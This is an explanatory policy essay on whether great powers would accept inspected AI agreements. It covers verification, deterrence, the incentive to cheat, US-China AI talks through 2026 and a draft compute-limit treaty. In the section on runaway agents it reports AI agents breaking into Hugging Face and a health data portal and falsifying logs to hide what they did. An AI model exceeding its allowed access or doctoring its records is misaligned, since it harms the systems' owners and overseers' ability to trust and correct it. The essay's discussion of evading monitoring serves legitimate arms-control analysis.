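# Would China and other great powers sign an AI agreement with inspection rights? The case for a deal, deterrence and nonproliferation compared

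## The question and the three routes

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train each system by running an enormous number of calculations on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. These calculations adjust the system's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The computing power used is called "compute". Many AI researchers expect further rounds of training to lead to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

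Governments have begun to treat that prospect as a security issue. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of what it had built might harm everybody. One country's laws cannot remove either danger, so some researchers want rival powers to agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles. Such an agreement needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. States can do some of this without permission through national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence they use without entering another state's territory. Inspection rights go further by entitling another state or an international body to examine sites, equipment or records. It is unclear whether the United States, China and the other great powers would grant such rights over their AI industries.

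Compute is the easiest thing to limit because chips are physical objects that people can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three tasks: locating compute, confirming that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirming that the reported tests of a model are authentic. A compute threshold, a legal limit on the total calculations in a training run, would define "large." *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends verification to research itself, on the ground that better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing if only compute were limited.

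That work mentions a technical body, with staff from some of the signatory countries, that would do the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes having human auditors monitor the leading laboratories in both countries from inside. In either design, inspectors would enter the premises of private companies, which have their own trade secrets to protect.

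### Three ways to restrain AI development

An inspected agreement limits what the states that sign it can build and, through them, what companies on their soil can build. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one version, "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause the most advanced development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Because the agreement works by consent, it does not bind criminal groups or countries that stay outside it, and they do not have to admit inspectors.

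Deterrence does not require states to sign an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of sabotage to discourage such bids. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MAIM constrains great powers by changing their intentions. A government keeps its chips and engineers but holds back from a bid for monopoly because it expects rivals to sabotage the project. The paper does not rely on MAIM against terrorists, whom it regards as less predictable than states.

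To counter terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from spreading to more actors. The tools are export licences, records of each chip's location and tight security around weights, adapted from the control of uranium. Nonproliferation limits what an actor can do, whatever that actor intends, and leaves the leading powers free to build. In practice the same tools can also constrain great powers. Their example of smuggling is a hypothetical facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. A licence system that stops this shipment constrains China without its consent, so it is a tool of great-power rivalry as well as a defence against terrorism.

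The routes are partly compatible. A chip register built to stop smuggling could give treaty inspectors their starting inventory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections from a rival, since a government whose data centres are harmless would want to prove it.

### Grades of commitment

"Agreement" covers very different promises. The least demanding is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline or notification that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Under a declared norm, governments state publicly what they will or will not do, and the main penalty for breaking their word is a damaged reputation. Under a binding limit without inspectors, a treaty sets a cap or a ban, and each party monitors the other with national technical means. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example,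 capped battleship tonnage but gave no right to visit shipyards. A binding limit with inspectors adds the right to enter the other's sites, which Washington and Moscow granted each other for intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from mixing up these kinds of agreement. On 8 September 2026, the Center for American Progress reports, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is an argument against stopping alone or relying on a promise. It doesn't apply to a hotline, or settle what Washington should do if inspectors could confirm that Chinese laboratories had stopped too. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call a moratorium treaty without verification "toothless", which is an objection to declared norms and unchecked limits. They also argue that states will renege on treaties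 with no threat of force behind them, and that objection does apply to inspected limits.

People also make the opposite mistake and take progress on light commitments as a sign that heavy ones are near. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. A government could follow both sets of recommendations and still refuse to let a foreign inspector into a data centre.

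### The incentive to cheat

Each side benefits from a limit on AI only if the other side keeps to it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust if cheating is detectable enough, and the consequences severe enough, that complying is rational. A short calculation shows how much detection is enough.

Let R be what a party gains when both sides comply, T what it gains by cheating undetected, and C what it is left with if it cheats and the other side catches it. Let p be the chance that the other side catches it in time. On average cheating yields (1 − p)T + pC, so a party that weighs only these payoffs complies if

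R ≥ (1 − p)T + pC.

Solving for p gives p ≥ (T − R)/(T − C). Suppose R = 3, C = 1 and T = 5. Then p must be at least 0.5, so an even chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If T alone rises to 20, p must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but whenever T > R > C, a larger prize for cheating requires a higher chance of detection.

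This is awkward for advocates of a superintelligence treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The more seriously a government takes that comparison, the more it has to gain by cheating, and the more it will suspect its rival of making the same calculation. Fear of losing control has the opposite effect. If leaders believe that a secret project might well destroy them along with everyone else, the gain from cheating, T, shrinks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the more an agreement reduces the probability of catastrophe, the more a state gives up by abandoning it. So how much detection an agreement needs depends partly on what leaders believe about the technology, and the two governments' beliefs may differ.

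C, the payoff to a cheat who is caught, depends on how the other side responds. With T back at 5, a mild response that leaves C at 2 raises the necessary detection probability p from 0.5 to about 0.67. At C = 3, a caught cheat does as well as a state that complies, so only certain detection would be enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out an opponent's violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, better inspectors would raise the chance of detection but would not make the response any stronger.

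### Breakout time

The inequality depends heavily on cheating being discovered "in time", which means early enough for the other side to respond before the breakout time runs out. Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts cheating, to gain the advantage the agreement exists to prevent. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so a navy that learned of one late could still respond. Nobody knows how long the breakout time would be for a secret AI project.

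Gan, an economist, has modelled how long a follower six months behind the leader would need to catch up by cheating during a pause. His inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. In the model, however, computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, and a cheat can use all of it for research. A follower that starts cheating after a year of compliance therefore needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspectorate that takes ten months to discover a violation would catch a cheat in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

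His payoffs fit the same inequality. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2 and getting caught 1.0, so the necessary p is 0.7/2.2, about 32 percent. This threshold is low because, in his example, a successful cheat receives only about a quarter more than an honest party. It is also only a threshold for deterrence, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

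As the follower's breakout time shrinks, keeping p at 32 percent takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

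Faster detection would ease all of this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if checks ran in near real time, a party that cheated would have to complete its decisive move quickly, perhaps within hours. Whether anyone can build such checks and whether a government would tolerate them are separate questions.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

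Gan measures the burden of monitoring in resources, but governments have historically worried more about what inspectors would see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory. They attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection that reveals enough to verify a limit may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state.

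In their formal model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. More access raises the chance of catching a violation, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, because its inspectors learn where the other state's assets are and how well it defends them. Detection must therefore be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum p. Access must also be limited enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum p. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

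One of their results qualifies the lesson about large prizes. If inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the parties could add inspectors until detection was good enough. A large prize prevents a deal only when the extra access it requires is dangerous to grant.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. The government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and could have shown this by giving inspectors full access. But that would have let them into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, and senior American officials took the obstruction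 as proof of hidden weapons.

Democracies have felt the same fear. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces partly because its military stocks had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties of the period succeeded because spies and newspapers could track battleship construction, so no country had to admit inspectors.

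They argue that three things make the trade-off worse. A small, quick activity spread over many sites requires more intrusive inspection than a large, slow one at a few plants. Each visit risks exposing more when secrets are kept near what is being inspected. And a state that controls its press and conceals much of its affairs has more to lose from inspection than an open one.

Negotiators can soften the trade-off. The usual method is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. A neutral third party could also carry out the inspection and report only its verdict, though both sides would have to believe that the team included no spies. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the idea, which they call speculative, of using AI systems as the inspectors. The systems would examine code on site and disclose only whether the site complied.

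### When civil and military uses look alike

Banks, hospitals and armies can run the same kind of AI software on the same kind of chip, a difficulty that battleships did not pose. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civil and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some arms control fails. They separate distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civil one, from integration, which is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Poor distinguishability forces inspectors to look more closely, and high integration makes close inspection more dangerous because the inspected object sits among so many others.

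The two authors sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties and examined the attempts to control each. Some technologies changed groups as they developed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil and military uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Risk to secrets, which states can manage: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Civil and military uses hard to tell apart** | Hard to detect cheating, but inspectors can help: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space technology from the 1970s |

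Nuclear technology shows that states may accept inspection even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and satellite images cannot show which. States still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the isolation of the nuclear industry. A visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

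By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s but never agreed on a ban. Moscow wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Washington refused, and struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe find only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they count it as flawed because of its verification problems.

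They also place AI in the dead zone, and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail even after governments understand the technology better. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which builds on Coe and Vaynman, likewise concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

These verdicts deserve weight, but their scope is limited. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data set technologies that only support or form part of weapons, such as microprocessors, so what they say about AI is an extrapolation from other cases. They also have in mind an inspector who reads source code to find out whether a system is military. If a treaty instead set a compute threshold and banned every training run above it, whoever conducted it and for whatever purpose, inspectors would not have to tell military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable option for the 1920s,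 a ban on making any mechanised vehicle, civil or military. It would have been easier to check, but it would have deprived the world of cars and tractors. A ban on all large training runs would likewise prevent the development of some medicines and other products, and it would still bring inspectors into data centres that handle other people's business.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour where they cannot regulate capability. Governments could forbid certain uses of AI and watch for the effects. The drawback, they say, is that a victim can respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for an AI-run attack on a power grid, since the victim survives to retaliate. But a secret training run has no visible effect until its owner uses the finished system, so a rule about behaviour gives little protection to a government that fears a rival will reach superintelligence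 first.

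## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI, with long gaps, since November 2023. That month President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in California and agreed to open a dialogue on AI, as NDTV's *Biden Calls Xi "Dictator" After Meeting To Strike Deals On Fentanyl, AI* reported. When reporters asked Biden whether he trusted Xi, he quoted the old arms control saying "Trust but verify". Three years later the two governments have a dialogue, a promised hotline and some similar language about human control, but no limits on what either country can build and no inspection rights.

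Most of the record consists of the separate accounts each government publishes after a meeting and the details officials later add in interviews. A government can more easily disown a promise that only the other side's officials have described than one it has published itself.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries held the first round of the dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, agreed on no specific project or new rules. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides wanted to continue, but the talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) concludes from Geneva that each delegation should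 pair its senior officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. Both governments stated, in separate accounts of the meeting, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's endorsement was new, while the United States had already adopted a similar policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

The promise of human control was easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. The leaders did not define control. They also left out the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, which could shape the decision even if a human formally makes it. They offered no way to check compliance, and it is hard to think of one because outsiders cannot observe a president making the decision.

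### The Beijing summit of May 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The public announcement came from China's Foreign Ministry, whose spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the state news agency's short report of his remarks, contains no agenda, date or list of participants.

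Two days earlier, the White House had published its own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Hindustan Times summary, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but has no item on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that month that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to an interview reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also discussed Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said he expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their software.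 Washington was therefore worried about hacking by AI before the incidents of that summer.

### Runaway agents and the September agreement

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks online without step-by-step instructions. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

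These incidents happened after the May agreement, so they cannot explain it, but they gave the talks a concrete problem to work on. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

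Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. The teams met just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the talks as part of a round of trade consultations and called them candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

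Trump and Xi then endorsed a dialogue and a channel. Late on 25 September the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the text. Xinhua published the Chinese government's version a day later, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

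| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
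| **The term "super intelligence"** | The leaders agreed to use it | Absent |
| **Arms control** | Trump advocated talks with Russia and China | Absent |

The two versions match closely on the dialogue and the channel, so these are the best-documented results of the process. Neither text defines an incident, names the offices that will exchange messages or gives a date for the channel to open. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments plan to speed up that work.

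The White House recorded an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not mean AI far better than humans. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the term, it said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. China's own text continued to call the technology AI. The White House had presented as agreed a term that Beijing had only declined to contradict, which is a reason for caution when an American official is the only source for what Xi accepted.

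### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. These were prepared remarks, so the American plan exists in writing, but they do not bind China.

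Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious on the same day. He told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" and that each side had heard the other's perspective, but that he had nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the talks "a work in progress". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

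Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to China's account, described in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The White House had not released its own account when CNA published its analysis. On AI, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

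The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He counted this agreement among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. But VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement.

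Xi's published words are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it. Xi had also called for human control of AI in September, in general terms and without mentioning the armed forces. The leaders may have agreed on a military rule and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have taken a general remark as a specific promise.

His wording also shifts within the same interview. "Any military decisions" would include firing an air defence system at an incoming missile, which has to happen within seconds. But he also said that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement, which covers little beyond decisions that leaders would expect to make anyway. "Involved" is vague too, since it could describe a general who weighs the options or an officer who approves every recommendation on a screen.

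Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that this looseness is a problem because China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's advice. A written version of Bessent's rule would still go further than the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons.

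It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, partly because the September texts do not specify who would attend. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the promised exchange as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the round took place when Xi raised AI with Trump. If the governments meant a working session between officials, neither CNA's account of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Rubio's technical conversations took place before 10 November, but he gave no dates.

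Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Rubio expected AI to come up there as well, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is the tariff cuts and the tariff truce.

### How far each item commits the two governments

On the scale of commitments set out earlier, every item falls into the two lightest grades.

| Item | Who put it in writing | Grade |
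|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Each side described them separately | Confidence-building measure |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Both, in separate accounts | Declared norm |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | China | Confidence-building measure |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both, in separate texts | Confidence-building measures; no sign yet that the channel works |
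| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September 2026 | China's text; CBS News cites both governments | Confidence-building measure, still to be concluded |
| Exchange of methods for testing models, November 2026 | United States, as an expectation | Confidence-building measure, planned |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Neither | Declared norm, if China confirms it |

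The exchange of testing methods comes closest to verification. Before inspectors could confirm that a laboratory's safety tests were real, both countries would have to agree on what a good test looks like. But Bessent mentioned practices, not results. A government could explain in detail how it tests models for hacking ability without revealing which ones failed.

Some who follow these talks want them to stay at this level. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation, and advise against anything resembling arms control. They would limit the exchange to shared risks such as cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University made a similar case to VOA, saying the realistic aim is for the two countries to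 discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system.

That approach suits two governments that distrust each other, because neither has to rely on the other's word. It also means the talks could meet their own goals for years without bringing the governments closer to a limit verified by inspections.

### What the incident channel needs in order to work

A missile hotline connects governments that control their own missiles, but AI incidents usually begin inside a private company, and the government may be among the last to find out. Before Washington can warn Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped, someone at the company has to notice and report it. Officials then have to judge whether it is serious enough to pass on, and people who understand the system have to explain what happened.

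Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the requirements to VOA in much the same order. Each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff, either in their existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

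Each country partly meets the first requirement. California's SB 53, a state law signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no role in relations with Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule covers damage to networks and data in general, and it may not require a Chinese developer to report an agent that has broken into someone else's system abroad.

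It was still undecided in mid-November what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

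Under Triolo's trigger, the two governments might use the line every week, mostly for messages about break-ins that hurt nobody. Under Chan's, they would use it rarely, but a warning might come only after the hospital's systems had failed. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would quickly refer anything involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders. Her approach suggests that one threshold may not be enough.

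Even a well-staffed channel helps only if each side can believe the other's messages. A government that had ordered a cyberattack would also call it an accident, so an innocent government would have to support its denial with evidence, most obviously logs of the agents' actions and instructions. The Hugging Face agents falsified their logs, so the company would first have to rebuild the true record. The government receiving the evidence would then want a way to confirm it, and the two sides would be discussing access to records, which is a small version of the inspection problem.

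Incident reports would also face the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspection, though with less at stake in each message. If Washington reported that an American agent had escaped from a test, Beijing would learn roughly what the model can do, which safeguards failed and how long the company took to notice. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

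Politics may also slow the work. In the weeks before Shenzhen, a scandal broke over the American chipmaker Nvidia's alleged links to Chinese smuggling and espionage, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules that same week. Analysts cited by The Straits Times expected the talks to survive the scandal. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely, because Beijing sees Trump's officials fighting one another and does not know whom to talk to.

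A domestic reporting duty would be useful even if the hotline were never used. It would give each government regular reports of what goes wrong in its own laboratories, and any later agreement would need that information. Each government could create such a duty without waiting for the other.

### What the two governments say against limits

Trump has publicly objected to regulating AI, though not always for the same reasons. Before the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports this alongside Xi's remarks at the White House about a shared "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's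 lead.

In Shenzhen he went further and told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In the same remarks, reported by VOA, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said "we have to watch it". That week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to CNA.

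The words "anything to control or stifle" would cover a cap on training even if only the United States and China had signed it. The phrase "globalist regulation" is narrower, since its natural target is a body like the United Nations. The Fox News remark suggests that he might accept some shared safety rules, though he gave no details. So far his administration has agreed to talk and to send warnings, both of which leave American companies free to build what they like.

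China's published statements from the September summit contain no comparable refusal. Xinhua's eight points neither repeat Trump's claim that Beijing wants to leave AI where it is nor propose a limit. Xi's demand that AI stay under human control sounds stricter than anything Trump has said, but it does not specify a model or activity that China would give up, or a threshold it would observe.

Xi's complaint was about restrictions on China. He told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He did not mention chips in that passage, but American export controls are the obvious example of guarding against China. Bessent took the opposite view after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to keep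 their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A mutual limit would require Washington to stop extending that lead and Beijing to stop trying to close it.

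## What an inspected AI agreement would contain

Researchers outside government have drafted a treaty limiting AI, though Washington and Beijing have not published even an outline of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the treaty's articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

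They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest that governments approach it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. The draft is still useful because readers can use its numbers to work out how fast a cheat could move and what inspectors would have to notice.

### A council of two

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and keep the records. The Council would act only when all its members agreed, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

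Challenge inspections also need the Council's unanimous approval. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in Guizhou, China itself would have to vote to inspect it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by leaving the decision to a majority of a 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could send inspectors into China or the United States over that country's objection, which makes the inspection right stronger but the treaty harder for either country to sign.

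The two-member version relies less on challenge inspections. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, without needing a vote, and each country would also use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. If one government vetoed an inspection, the other would grow suspicious, although governments sometimes refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to the treaty, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

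### Limits on training

The draft sets an upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) on a training run.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Before a run in the monitored band begins, the government must report it and give the technical body access to the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both countries must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also grant exemptions, such as for medicine and self-driving cars.

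Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Counting operations avoids that problem and gives inspectors something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification depends on measurements that trained experts can check independently, such as the neutron readings that distinguished two outwardly identical missiles. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

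Leading developers were already exceeding the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Many of them are open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The draft therefore lets people keep using them but sets a stricter compute limit on retraining them.

### Registering the chips

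Enforcing a training limit requires knowing where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

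Each country's register would list the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had arranged for someone to certify its destruction. Otherwise a government could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

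Scher and colleagues also consider registering the largest sites first and smaller ones later, as intelligence services get better at finding them. But this would give a government more time to hide chips.

### How fast a data centre could break the limit

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For N chips, the time needed to reach the limit is

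t = 10²⁴ / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

Sixteen chips would therefore take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50 percent utilisation. The table gives both versions, along with how hard they think it would be to find a site of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | Finding the site |
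|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

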